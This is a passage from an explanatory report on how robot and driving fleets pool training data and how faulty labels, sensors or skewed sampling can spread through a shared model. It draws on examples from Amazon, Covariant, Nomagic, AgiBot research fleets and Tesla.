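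The extent of the effect on other sites is an inference. Suppose a site with worn cups handles 40% of the fleet's padded envelopes and picks 70% of them successfully, while the other sites succeed with 95%. The pooled success rate for envelopes is 85%. If robots at every site succeed with 90% of boxes, a shared model might make every robot pick boxes before envelopes, including the robots with good cups.

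That would probably do little harm. The robots still have to pick the envelopes eventually, so the fleet keeps recording results. The score will recover after the site replaces its cups. An error about where to grip an envelope could last much longer, because the robots can avoid a grip position indefinitely.

Amazon stores each work cell's station code with its data. A predictor that used the code could learn that one station fails more often than the rest, which would limit much of the damage to that station. Li and colleagues do not list the code among the most important features.

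A labelling fault could spread similarly. In the 2025 trial, a perception system determined whether each package had reached the mobile robot. If a camera at one site slipped and the system began recording misses as successes, the shared model would overrate some picks. Robots elsewhere would then try those picks, and their correctly labelled failures would bring the scores back down. But if the system recorded successes as misses, robots would avoid those picks, so the error could persist.

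Amazon's choice of training data could give more influence to picks wrongly recorded as failures. Failures made up 15% of the training set but about 6% of the test sets, so a recorded failure, correct or not, counted roughly three times as much as it would have in a random sample. If a software update introduced the same labelling error at every site, no site would have correct records to contradict it.

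Comparing predicted failures with actual ones could catch many of these faults. If the predictor forecasts 40 failures in 1,000 picks and a work cell has 70, something is almost certainly wrong, because chance would normally change the count by only about six. A suspiciously low count would also be worth investigating, since the cell's camera may be missing failures. Li and colleagues said they intended to use the predictor to monitor the robots' health. The check would work best with a model trained before the fault began, because a retrained one may have learned to predict the extra failures. A person would still have to find out whether the cause was a worn cup or a slipped camera.

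### DeepFleet and warehouse traffic

Amazon also pools data from the mobile robots that carry shelves and packages. *DEEPFLEET* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, presents four models that learned traffic patterns from hundreds of thousands of these robots in warehouses around the world.

The most accurate of the four models overall predicts whether a given robot will move forward, turn, wait, or load or unload something. Its inputs are the positions, headings, destinations and loads of that robot and its 30 nearest neighbours, along with the surrounding floor. Amazon trained it on about 5 million robot-hours of data. To forecast traffic across a whole floor, a program applies every robot's predicted action, makes a robot wait if another has reserved the space, and repeats the process.

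The team tested the models on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that it had kept out of training, forecasting 60 seconds at a time. After an adjustment for differences in timing, this model's predicted paths were an average of 8.7 metres from the real ones. Its estimate of the share of time lost to congestion was off by 3.4%. A much larger model that treated the floor as an image was off by 25 metres on paths and 187% on congestion.

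Amazon wanted to use these models to forecast congestion and choose routes, but was still developing those uses when the paper came out. Using the forecasts to direct traffic could create another version of the selection problem. Suppose the model correctly predicts a jam in one aisle every Monday morning, and the software sends robots another way. The jam doesn't happen, the new data shows a clear aisle, and the retrained model may stop predicting the jam. The robots then go back to the aisle and get stuck. Recording each diversion and giving that information to the model would help, as would occasionally leaving the usual routes unchanged.

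### Pooling data from different customers

Robin's data comes from Amazon's own warehouses. Robot suppliers can pool data from many companies, but they have published their results mostly in announcements and interviews, without the detailed counts in Amazon's papers.

Covariant, a robotics company in California, released RFM-1, a model with 8 billion parameters, in March 2024. Covariant says it combined data from the internet with "tens of millions of trajectories", or recorded robot movements, collected from dozens of customers. The model learned to predict the next item in sequences of text, images, video, robot actions and physical measurements. According to Covariant, it can generate a video of what an action would do, which lets a robot compare several actions before choosing one. Bad recordings could therefore affect both the outcomes the robot predicts and the movements it chooses.

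Amazon later obtained a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's models and hired about a quarter of its employees, while Covariant continued to serve its other customers. Through the licence, Amazon's robots could benefit from what the models learned in dozens of other companies' warehouses, or inherit faults from that training, even if Amazon never received the original recordings. The announcement does not mention whether the agreement covered recordings.

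Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting robots, says it trained its PRIME-1 model on 20 million images from 150,000 hours of work in US warehouses, about 1% of the data it had collected. How Ambi chose that 1% could matter a great deal, because a random sample would contain mostly images from the busiest sites. The first stage of training used images without outcome labels, so mislabelled picks could not affect it, but images taken through a dirty lens could. Ambi then adapts the model to particular tasks, such as picking packages and checking quality.

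Ambi's data comes from identical machines, which avoids some of the differences between Robin's work cells, but a design fault would appear in every machine. Jeff Mahler, Ambi's technology chief, said in an article republished by the company that before PRIME-1, it typically released models with more recent data about once a month. At that pace, a bad batch of data could affect every customer within weeks, though a correction could reach them just as quickly.

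The most recent of these models comes from the Polish company Nomagic. Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, reports that Nomagic has deployed a vision-language-action model in live warehouses, starting with the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron. Nomagic trains its models on data from its working robots, which it says make two million successful picks a month for the fashion retailer Zalando alone.

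Nomagic says the model roughly halved how often its robots' own errors required human help. The company aimed the model at the most common causes of these interventions, so the result may not carry over to rarer ones, and the report gives no underlying counts. Nomagic acknowledges that the model is less than 99.9% reliable on its own. The company's older software supervises the model, catches errors and enforces safety limits.

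That arrangement should reduce the harm from a bad update, as long as the older software detects the error. It also makes accurate records more important. If the older software corrects a pick and the data records only a success, the next model may learn to repeat the action that needed correcting. This is an inference about the design, and Nomagic may well record such corrections separately.

### Who may pool what

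A company that runs its own robots in its own warehouses can largely decide how to use their data, while a supplier usually depends on what its contracts allow. *Who Owns What Robots Learn?* (Stapp, 2026) recommends that contracts explicitly cover the source data, the right to train on it, any model adapted to one site, and the use of the model in operation. Large buyers now negotiate training rights and model ownership directly. These questions are worth settling early because data from different sites blends in a shared model, and there is no straightforward way to measure or remove one site's contribution.

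Suppliers' terms often cover access to data more fully than training. The robot maker ABB lists customers' rights under the EU's Data Act, including the rights to receive their data in a machine-readable format and have it shared with others. None of these rights settles whether ABB may train its own models on the data, so a reported statement that it does not do this remains unconfirmed. The question matters for warehouses because ABB launched a vision-based AI system for fashion logistics in October 2026, as Singsit (2026) reported in *ABB adds closed-loop physical AI to fashion logistics automation*.

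Under a data notice from Teradyne Robotics (2025), which covers Universal Robots arms and MiR mobile robots, customers can export all the data their robots generate. They can also ask the supplier to stop sharing certain data with a third party, which is different from asking the supplier to stop its own use of the data.

ANYbotics' *Robot Data Policy* states more directly how the supplier uses robot data. The company, which makes four-legged inspection robots rather than warehouse arms, collects logs from them to improve its algorithms and find performance problems. The logs include distance travelled, power consumption and the activities performed. The robots discard most of their sensor data immediately. A policy like this lets a supplier learn from many customers, but operational logs would be much less useful than images for training a model to pick up packages.

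Governments can restrict pooling too. In November 2026, Chinese regulators blocked SoftBank's $5.4 billion purchase of ABB's robotics division (Wessling, 2026, *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics*). They were reportedly concerned that robot data would go overseas and be used to train AI models. If a supplier sells robots in a country but cannot use data from them, its shared model may be less suited to the packages and working conditions there.

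One site's contribution is hard to remove from a shared model, which also complicates repairs. A supplier that discovers a faulty sensor can retrain the model without the affected recordings, but only if it has kept the rest of the data and knows which site each recording came from. If the supplier deletes a departing customer's recordings, they still influence any model already trained on them, and any fault in them becomes harder to trace.

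## Two research fleets that retrain while they work

Suppliers such as Covariant and Nomagic have published little about how they retrain their models or what went wrong. Two research projects from 2026 describe the whole loop, including some bad results. Both used two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot, whose staff worked on the studies. The projects train their robots differently, so a wrong record would do different damage in each. *Learning while Deploying*, by Wang and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning. *Learning from Fleet Experience* presents Collective Experience Learning (CEL), in which the robots copy the fleet's own successes.

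### Learning from a score at the end

Wang and colleagues trained one vision-language-action model for eight tasks. Four were grocery jobs, such as restocking a freezer and moving misplaced items to the right shelf. The other four took three to five minutes each: brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box. Four of the 16 robots did the grocery jobs, and three worked on each of the long tasks.

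The training program drew each batch in roughly equal parts from two replay buffers. The team filled the offline buffer before the robots started work. It held 337 hours of expert demonstrations, 128 hours of attempts by older policies, and 188 hours of "play", in which a person deliberately explored ways to fail. The online buffer started empty and received every new attempt, including human interventions. After four hours it held about 60 robot-hours of data.

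The even split gives fresh data a lot of influence. If the program drew evenly within each buffer, an hour of fresh recording counted about 11 times as much as an hour of old recording by the end of the run. After the first hour of work, when the online buffer was smaller, the ratio would have been over 40. This helps the policy adapt quickly, but it also magnifies the effect of an early fault. A robot on a long task was one of 16 in the fleet but supplied about a third of the fresh data for that task.

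The reward was 1 if an attempt ended in success and 0 otherwise. Brewing tea takes thousands of small movements, so the program has to work out which of them deserve credit. As in *QT-Opt*, it learns a Q-function, Q(s, a), but here the situation s also includes the robot's instruction, and a is a chunk of 30 movements lasting about a second. Training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ³⁰ · V_τ(s′)

where r is the reward received during the chunk, s′ is the situation at the end of it, and V_τ(s′) is an optimistic estimate of what s′ is worth. The discount γ is 0.9999 per movement, which makes a success four minutes away worth about half as much as an immediate one.

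A second network produces the optimistic estimate, V_τ. For each situation, it predicts the distribution of the recorded actions' Q-values over 201 possible values between −0.1 and 1.1. V_τ is the point that a fraction τ of this distribution does not exceed. During online training, τ starts from 0.9, and the program lowers it when the distribution is spread out, because a wide spread suggests that the network is unsure.

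For example, the buffer might hold ten actions for an awkward moment in pouring tea, eight with a Q-value of 0.2 and two with 0.9. The average is 0.34, but V at τ = 0.9 is 0.9. The earlier actions that led to this moment therefore get credit for making a good pour possible. When the team replaced the distribution with a single optimistic number per situation, the average score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

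The program then adjusts the policy towards a target:

π\*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

Here π\*(a | s) is the probability that the target policy gives to action a in situation s. The reference policy, π_β, learned from the demonstrations and stays fixed afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. A larger temperature λ reduces how far Q moves the target policy from the reference. The team set λ to 2. With that setting, if the reference policy is equally likely to take two actions whose Q-values are 1 and 0, the target policy takes the better one 62% of the time.

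This formula probably offers some protection against bad data, though the team did not test that. An error of 1 in Q, close to the largest possible, would change the odds between two actions by a factor of only about 1.65. An action that the reference policy almost never takes would stay rare. But a four-minute task has about 240 chunks, so small changes can add up, and training only approximates the target. The model produces an action by refining random noise over several steps, and the program uses the slope of Q at the finished action to calculate a correction for each step.

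The final policy scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.76 for the reference policy and 0.88 after training on the offline buffer alone. The 0.95 combines the success rate on the grocery tasks with a step score on the long tasks, where evaluators gave each step 1 point for a clean success, 0.5 for a success with a small flaw or one retry, and 0 for a failure. The average on the long tasks was 0.91, up from 0.68 for the reference policy. A score of 0.91 could mean that nearly every attempt finished, with some retries, or that quite a few attempts failed a step.

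In an eight-hour run, a finished attempt was typically available for training after 41 seconds, and a new policy typically reached a robot 38 seconds after release. Both a bad record and a correction could therefore start to affect the other robots within minutes.

### The earlier system, SOP

Wang and colleagues built on *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for Scalable Online Post-training. *SOP* used ten AgiBot robots to restock groceries, fold laundry and assemble boxes, with one model for all three tasks. In the most successful version, a person took over when a robot was about to fail, and the model learned by imitating the corrections. After three hours, the success rates were 94%, 96% and 98%.

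Corrections are not always good training data. When Wang and colleagues tried the same correction method on their eight tasks, the average score rose from 0.76 to 0.85, but the score on the tea task fell from 0.64 to 0.60. They suspect that people correct robots inconsistently.

*SOP* also changes the mix of old and new data as it trains. For each task, the share of examples from the online buffer is

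exp(α · l_on) / (exp(α · l_on) + exp(l_off))

where l_on and l_off are the model's recent average errors on online and offline data, and α is a constant above 1 that favours online data. The program keeps the share between 20% and 80%. If the model predicts the new data badly, it gets more of it.

That makes sense when the new data shows situations the model hasn't learned yet. But wrong data is also hard to predict. Judging from the formula, if a robot started storing scrambled movements, l_on would rise and the program would draw more examples from the buffer that contained them, up to the 80% limit.

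### Copying the fleet's own successes

CEL also begins with human demonstrations and corrections, but *Learning from Fleet Experience* treats surprising corrections in the opposite way from *SOP*. It reports that 5–10% of the examples in a batch had unusually large errors, and that training skipped the worst ones. It cautions that a large error does not prove the recorded action was wrong. Some of the skipped examples may have been rare corrections that the model needed.

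After this stage, the robots supply all the actions, and people only watch for safety, reset the scene and label each attempt as a success or a failure. CEL trains a separate policy for each of five tabletop tasks: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, a phone-charging routine, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box.

A policy can improve by copying only its own successes. For example, a robot might grip a phone case by the edge in half of its attempts, which works 90% of the time, and by the middle in the other half, which works 60% of the time. In 100 attempts, it would succeed 45 times with the edge grip and 30 times with the middle grip. If the policy copies those 75 successes, it will use the edge grip 60% of the time, and after another round 69%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* proves more generally that copying successes from the current policy moves the policy, on average,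 in the direction that increases its chance of success fastest.

Training the policy to copy every success equally lowered its success rate from 79.2% to 64.2% on 16 robots packing phones. One likely reason is that the robot can already do most of the steps in a successful run, so most of the training goes to those steps.

CEL uses failures to decide which parts of successful runs to train on more. When an attempt fails, the program takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It searches the successful runs for similar stretches, comparing camera images and joint positions and allowing for some difference in speed. It keeps the ten best matches, adds a second on either side of each, and raises the priority of the actions in them. In one example, a robot toppled the lid of the phone box, and the search found three runs in which a robot had put the lid on correctly.

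The priority w of each one-second chunk of successful action changes as follows:

w ← 0.88 · w + overlap

The overlap is the fraction of the chunk that lies inside a matched stretch. A new chunk starts with a priority of 0.5. After one failure, its priority is 1.44 if all of it matched and 0.44 if none of it did, so the program trains on the matched chunk about three times as often. The factor of 0.88 makes old failures matter less over time. With this search, the 16-robot fleet reached 86.7% instead of 64.2%.

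The team tested each policy in 120 trials, 60 on each of two robots that had collected no training data. With the largest fleet used for each task, success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. On phone packaging, training with 96 robots raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%, too large a gain to be luck. Six people who did the same job by remote control averaged 75%, though their individual rates ranged from 25% to 95%.

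### When a small fleet made things worse

The table shows the success rate, in percent, after CEL training with fleets of different sizes. A dash means the team reported no test at that size.

| Task | Before | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 98.3 | – | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | – | – | – |
| T-shirt | 85.8 | – | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | – | – | – |
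| Phone charging | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
| Stool | 81.7 | – | – | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | – | – |
| Phone packaging | 79.2 | – | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

Training with eight robots lowered success on stool assembly and phone packaging, but each drop is small enough to be chance in 120 trials. The results for the smallest fleet are harder to dismiss as chance, because it ended up below its starting point on all five tasks. Success fell by about 20 percentage points on phone charging with two robots and about 28 on phone packaging with four. The team tentatively suggests that a small fleet's successes may not cover all the situations in which the policy fails, so the search finds little useful material.

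In the earlier stage, in which people correct the robots, corrections from a single robot cut success on stool assembly from 63.3% to 1.7%, and on phone charging from 15.8% to 0.8%. Phone packaging stayed at 1.7%. A single robot's corrections helped on the two easier tasks, flowers and T-shirts. The team suggests that the drops may have occurred because the policy fitted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

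*SOP* had no such collapse. On the grocery tasks, it reached 80.5% with one robot, 88.7% with two and 92.5% with four. The difference has at least two possible explanations. *SOP* always drew at least 20% of its examples from older demonstrations, which may have stopped the model from forgetting them, while CEL's correction stage trained only on the new corrections. CEL's tests also used robots that had collected no data, and *SOP* does not mention doing this. A policy fitted to one workstation will look much better if it is tested there.

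More robots did not always help at the correction stage either. Stool assembly succeeded 80% of the time with eight robots but 63.3% with 16. The CEL team suggests the operators may have had too many robots to watch, though the data also changed.

Neither study separates the effect of more robots from the effect of more data. Each CEL robot worked for the same length of time, so 96 robots collected far more experience than 16. The gain could have come from the variety of robots and workstations, or just from the extra attempts. Running 16 robots for six times as long would help settle this. The answer matters for bad data because adding healthy stations reduces a faulty station's share of the records, while a longer run does not.

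The robots also contributed unevenly. In the 96-robot run, individual robots completed between 45 and 222 attempts, and some mostly succeeded while others mostly failed. The reliable robots therefore supplied more of the actions to copy, and the unreliable ones had more influence on which actions training emphasised. If a robot kept dropping screws because of a loose gripper, its failures could direct training towards a step that the policy already did well. This is an inference, and the team did not report tracing individual robots' influence.

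### How a wrong success label could spread

Both systems rely on people to judge whether an attempt succeeded, which can be difficult. Under the CEL team's test rules, a flower-arranging attempt fails if the vase moves more than 2 cm, and a phone box must be fully closed. The 96 robots finished about 24 attempts a minute, and each one needed a label. Neither study reports how often the labels were wrong, so the following account is inferred from the algorithms.

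In CEL, random mistakes would mostly slow learning down. If operators called 20% of failures successes, the robot with two grips would use the edge grip 57.5% of the time after one round, instead of 60%. A consistent mistake could lead the policy to use the worse grip more often. If the middle grip failed by cracking the underside of the case, where the operator can't see it, all 50 attempts with that grip would count as successes, compared with 45 for the edge grip.

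CEL's search could make this worse. The runs it searches include any failure labelled as a success, which may look more like other failures than any real success does. Suppose one of 100 stored runs has a false label. With equal copying, it would supply 1% of the training examples. If the search selected it every time a robot made the same mistake, it would take one of the ten places and receive about a tenth of the added priority. The robots would then practise the actions that lead to the mistake they were supposed to avoid. However, operators are most likely to mislabel near misses, which may not look much like obvious failures.

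A false success would eventually leave CEL's buffer, which keeps only recent runs. Based on the published settings, the buffer for the 96-robot fleet would hold about 2,400 successful phone-packaging runs, and the fleet would need at least 100 minutes to replace them. By then, the policy could have learned from the false success many times.

In the reinforcement-learning system, a false label puts a reward of 1 at the end of a failed attempt. Training then raises Q for the final actions, which raises the estimated value of the situation just before them, and so on back through the task. Correct labels counteract this, so if the same action appears in 20 similar attempts and only one has a false reward, its Q-value will settle near 0.05. But V, the optimistic estimate, is computed across different actions. If false rewards have inflated the Q-values of more than a tenth of the recorded actions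 in a situation, V at τ = 0.9 will take the inflated value, and earlier actions that lead there will gain credit too. This is most likely in rare situations with few records.

So an error can spread further back through a task in the reinforcement-learning system than in CEL, but the reinforcement-learning system is better at unlearning it, because a correctly labelled failure directly lowers the value of the actions in that attempt. In CEL, a failure can only promote alternatives and never marks an action as bad. CEL also has no fixed reference policy to limit how far it drifts, and it does not carry the human demonstrations over into its buffer. But as Wang and colleagues describe it, the reinforcement-learning system's online buffer keeps growing, so a false label might stay there for the rest of the run.

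The opposite mistake, labeling a success as a failure, seems less serious in CEL because the fleet loses one good example and the search promotes other successes that resemble it. In the reinforcement-learning system, the same mistake would make good actions look worthless until enough correct labels outweighed it.

A second person could relabel a sample of attempts, which would at least give an error rate. The value network could also help choose the sample. In one successful tea run, its most likely value rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, while in a failed run it rose only from 0.5 to 0.6. An attempt labelled a success would be worth rechecking if its value never rose. This would work less well for a consistent labelling mistake, because the network would have learned the same mistake.

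### Actions stored with the wrong image

The CEL team took more precautions against mismatched records. These can occur, for example, when a control program crashes and its replacement receives a movement meant for an earlier image. This is also an immediate hazard, because the robot could make a movement that no longer suits the scene.

The system tags stations and workers separately. A station is a permanent place in the fleet, tied to one robot, and a worker is the program currently running there. A restarted robot keeps its station but gets a new worker identity. Every request to the server includes the station, worker, attempt and step. The server copies these into its reply and adds the version of the policy that computed the movement. A new worker discards any reply addressed to the previous worker.

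Two other rules support this check. When a program stops responding, the system shuts it down without checking whether it has crashed or is only slow, because a slow program might recover and send data alongside its replacement. Unfinished attempts stay at the robot's site until an operator has labelled them, so if a program crashes halfway through an attempt, none of it reaches the training data.

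In the 96-robot run, 19 of the 30 recorded faults began with a computing or network problem. However, *Learning from Fleet Experience* does not report how many outdated replies the workers threw away or how well the policy would have done without the check, so the check's practical benefit is unknown.

The check also can't detect a mismatch inside a program that is working normally. If a camera delivers its images half a second late, the image and the movement will still both carry the correct identity. An attempt can easily succeed despite a few such errors, and CEL would then copy the mismatched pairs. Comparing the arm's position in the image with the joint positions recorded at the same moment could reveal them.

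### Conditions of the experiments

The robots worked under close supervision by people who reset the scenes, labelled the attempts and could step in when something went wrong. *百台机器人如何“向同伴学习”？*, a video report by 孙, 张 and colleagues (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes the CEL experiment as a prototype validation. All of its training robots worked at a single site, and each training run lasted seven or eight hours. Each study used only one robot model, so the robots that the CEL team kept for testing were the same model as the rest. The tests therefore provide information about differences between individual machines, but not about other kinds of robot or a more varied set of workplaces.

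AGIBOT (2026) wrote in its announcement of *SOP* that performance dropped when the robots moved to unfamiliar environments and recovered after a few hours of online training. The company gave no figures for the drop or the recovery.

None of the three studies tested deliberate data poisoning. CEL's identity checks are designed to handle crashes, and a hostile operator using a properly registered robot would pass them. In *SOP*, a new robot can join the fleet just by connecting to the message queue that announces new recordings, with no change to the code. The published description does not explain how the queue would verify that a newcomer is a genuine robot.

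## Training data skewed toward a few drivers, cities and sites

Commercial fleets work in far more places than the two research fleets did, but a company can still end up training its shared model mostly on data from a few of those places, for example through its choice of which data to label. In July 2024, Business Insider reported that Tesla had prioritized data from certain drivers, including its chief executive, Elon Musk.

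### Priority drivers

Business Insider spoke to more than a dozen current and former Tesla employees, all but one anonymously, and Electrek reported their allegations in *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers*. They said that annotators, who review and label clips from customers' cars, examined material from Musk's cars especially closely. Several annotators said Tesla had assigned them to routes around Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter sites and a mansion Musk used to own. Three workers with direct knowledge said Tesla also had a system for prioritising drivers who were likely to post about the software online. Staff called these drivers "VIP" users and sometimes put their clips in special queues.

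One former employee felt that Tesla was deliberately improving Musk's car to make Autopilot look different from what it was. Other employees gave the more practical reason that people who make videos about the software push it to its limits, so their clips contain difficult situations worth learning from.

Electrek's account includes no reply from Tesla and no figures for how many clips received priority or how much the software improved on those routes, so the size of the effect is unknown. Its writer, Fred Lambert, had already noticed that the software drove worse in Quebec and the US Northeast than in influencers' videos, which came mainly from California. He had suspected that Tesla was training mostly on West Coast roads, which would explain the difference without any special treatment of individuals.

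Labelling can skew the training data even if cars upload clips evenly from everywhere. If c_k is the share of uploaded clips that come from group k, and ℓ_k is the fraction of those clips that annotators label, the group's share of the labelled data is

c_k ℓ_k / Σ c_j ℓ_j

where the sum runs over all groups. Suppose priority drivers supply 0.1% of the clips, and annotators label half of those but only 0.5% of everyone else's. The priority drivers' share of the labelled data is then about 9%, or 90 times their share of the uploads. If engineers also take their test clips from the labelled data, the test will favour the same roads, and the model will look better than most owners find it.

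A preference for certain drivers could also affect Tesla's current network, through the choice of whose driving it copies.

### Miles in North America and Europe

In its 2026 European filing, Tesla reports nearly 2 billion miles driven in 2025 with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on, about 1.9 billion of them in North America. In Europe, where customers could not yet use the system, Tesla's engineering drivers had covered just over 793,000 miles in eight countries, or about one mile for every 2,400 in North America.

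The training data is probably less skewed than the ratio suggests, because it comes largely from manual driving. Owners of Teslas with active safety features drove about 8.9 billion miles manually in Europe in 2025, compared with 25 billion in North America. If Tesla chose clips in proportion to those miles, Europe would supply about a quarter of them. Tesla has not published the actual share.

Assisted miles, which help Tesla find the software's mistakes, are skewed by type of road as well as by continent. In North America, 63% of assisted miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles, and 4% were on minor local roads, compared with 11% of manual miles. Manual driving also differs between continents. Arterial roads, which carry through traffic but are not motorways, accounted for 17% of manual miles in Europe and 10% in North America.

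Tesla reports that its engineering drivers covered 793,000 miles in Europe with no collisions due to the software. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because ordinary drivers could easily cover that distance without a collision too. At the rates Tesla gives for manually driven European cars with active safety features, they would average about 0.2 major collisions and 0.7 minor ones over that distance.

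Tesla cannot break down its fleet-wide results by weather, traffic or time of day, which also weakens its safety comparisons because these conditions may influence when drivers switch the system on. If drivers avoid using it on rainy nights, it will look safer than it is, and Tesla will collect fewer examples of how it fails in the rain. Tesla partly addresses this by testing on fixed routes in six European cities and reporting those results by weather and time of day. Reuters found that Tesla had exaggerated the system's safety to European regulators by claiming it was 10 times safer than human drivers, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026).

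### Tesla's launch in China

In China, Tesla had millions of cars but could not use their data. In January 2025, Musk said that Beijing would not let Tesla send training videos abroad and that the US restricted AI training in China, which left the company "in a bind", according to Semafor's *Tesla ‘in a bind’ over China plans as earnings disappoint* (2025). He also said, in remarks quoted by Notebookcheck, that Tesla was working around this by training on internet videos of Chinese streets to teach the software local signs and traffic rules. When Elluswamy later said that the first Chinese version had used no data from China, he presumably meant data from Tesla's cars.

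Tesla released an update to its Autopilot software in China on 25 February 2025. The software could navigate city streets, change lanes and respond to traffic lights. But a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that it was less advanced than the US version because it had too little training on Chinese roads and traffic rules, according to The Star's *Tesla updates autopilot software in China* (2025). Some owners complained that it fell short of what Tesla had advertised for years.

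The next day, a car blogger named Chen Zhen posted a video of a night drive in Beijing that had led to seven traffic fines, according to Zhu's *One night in Beijing*. A single test drive does not give a failure rate, but Musk had expected at least one local rule to cause trouble. Some Chinese bus lanes are closed to cars only at certain hours, and Automotive World's *Reports of Tesla FSD errors light up Chinese social media* quotes him as calling these lanes one of the biggest challenges in the country. Copying drivers from other countries would not be enough, because the network would have to learn what the Chinese signs mean.

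In March, Tesla paused a free trial of its driving-assistance software in China while it waited for regulatory approval, which the country's industry ministry had begun to require for such software updates in late February. Reuters' *Tesla halts driving-assistance software trial in China, pending approval* (2025) also noted that data laws still prevented Tesla from training on data from its 2 million cars in China. The approval rule applied to driving software in general, so the pause is not evidence that regulators had found a fault caused by skewed data.

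China published more detailed guidelines on exporting automotive data in February 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data* (2026), a company must pass a security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. Images and map coordinates that count as surveying data need a separate review first. DLA Piper's *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026) lists training data for assisted driving among the data the guidelines cover.

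Tesla responded by training in China. In August 2026, TechNode reported that the company was storing data in Shanghai and had been running an AI training centre in Lingang since February. In Gasgoo's *Tesla Establishes AI Training Center in China, Escalating Autonomous Driving Localization Battle*, Tesla vice-president Grace Tao said the company's assisted-driving data did not need to leave the country.

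On 4 December 2026, Tesla began releasing Tesla Assisted Driving in China, an upgrade that can handle city driving. According to TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026), it works only on selected cars with Tesla's AI4 computer, and drivers must supervise it continuously. The rollout does not show that China has given the broader approval Musk hopes for.

The progress between the two releases may not be due to local data, because Tesla also had almost two years to improve its software generally, and it has not published failure rates for either version. A model trained elsewhere probably already had many useful skills, such as backing up on a narrow road, but handled some local rules badly.

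If Tesla trains a separate version in Lingang, errors caused by faulty Chinese data might stay in China, along with any useful improvements. DLA Piper lists algorithms alongside training data, so sending the improved model abroad could be difficult too. Tesla has not disclosed whether its Chinese and international models share updates.

### Robot experiments on variety

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a robotics study, separates the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its variety, which none of the driving evidence does. The researchers collected demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that was easy to move between rooms. In the main experiments, they recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments for two tasks, pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its mat. They trained policies on different subsets of the data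 and tested them on a robot in eight new environments. Testers scored each step of the task, and a perfect attempt scored 1.

Adding environments helped much more than adding demonstrations in the same ones. This remained true when the team held the total number of demonstrations constant, which the AgiBot studies did not do. In the largest dataset, with 16 environments and more than 6,400 demonstrations, performance levelled off after about 800 demonstrations. When each environment had its own object, about 50 demonstrations per environment were enough.

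The gap between the policy's score and a perfect one roughly followed a power law:

1 − score = β · X^α

Here X is the number of environments, each with its own object, and β and α are constants fitted to the results, with α negative. On the mouse task, the policy scored 0.933 with 32 environments, and the fitted law predicts that reaching 0.99 would take 1,191. These figures imply that each doubling of the number of environments closes about 30% of the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1. The prediction goes far beyond the range the team tested, so it may well be wrong.

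Across four tasks, policies trained in 32 environments succeeded 85% to 92.5% of the time in new environments. But success rates varied a lot between environments. For pouring water, the average was 85%, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the eight test environments.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) investigated why training on more environments does not always help. The researchers studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings that different laboratories made in different settings. In a simulator, they told three models trained on it to put a spoon on a towel. All three repeatedly picked up a Coke can instead. Picking up a Coke can was a task in only one laboratory's data. The models had apparently learned to recognise the setting and do the task that usually went with it.

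Xing and colleagues call this shortcut learning. Their mathematical model has two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no camera viewpoints. Within each dataset, task and viewpoint are independent. The measure of how much the viewpoint reveals about the task, Ī, is

Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, measured in bits. Ī is 1 if the viewpoint reveals the task completely, and 0 if it reveals nothing. If each site has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so a robot could ignore its instructions and still do well on the training data. If each site has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and Ī falls to a third.

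The team also tested this on a real robot arm. They further trained π0, an existing vision-language-action model, on a small dataset in which one camera viewpoint always appeared with one object and instruction, and a second viewpoint with another. When the researchers swapped the pairings, the arm succeeded only 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both viewpoints, raised success to 75%. Generating artificial images of the original demonstrations from the other viewpoint instead raised it to 55%. The third object also added training data, but the model completely stopped following the viewpoint, which suggests that showing the same object from both viewpoints mattered.

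In another experiment, in simulation, the team increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero. The 2024 study also gave each environment its own object, yet its policies worked well in new places. This is probably because the robot did the same job everywhere, so recognising the room didn't help it decide what to do.

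This suggests that adding sites to a fleet helps most when their jobs overlap. If one customer packs only shoes under yellow light and another packs only books under white light, the model may learn to associate the lighting with the job. It could then handle shoes badly if the second customer starts selling them. Xing and colleagues did not identify which shortcuts matter in large datasets, so how often this happens in working fleets is unknown.

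### How a better average can hide a worse site

Suppose a robot fleet succeeds in 90% of its attempts at every site. The supplier then releases a new model, and the fleet's average rises to 93%, but the success rate falls to 70% at one site that does 5% of the work.

The success rate x at the other sites must satisfy

0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × x = 93

so x is about 94.2%. The table shows what this means over 100,000 attempts.

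| | Attempts | Failures, old model | Failures, new model | New success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small site | 5,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 70% |
| Other sites | 95,000 | 9,500 | 5,500 | 94.2% |
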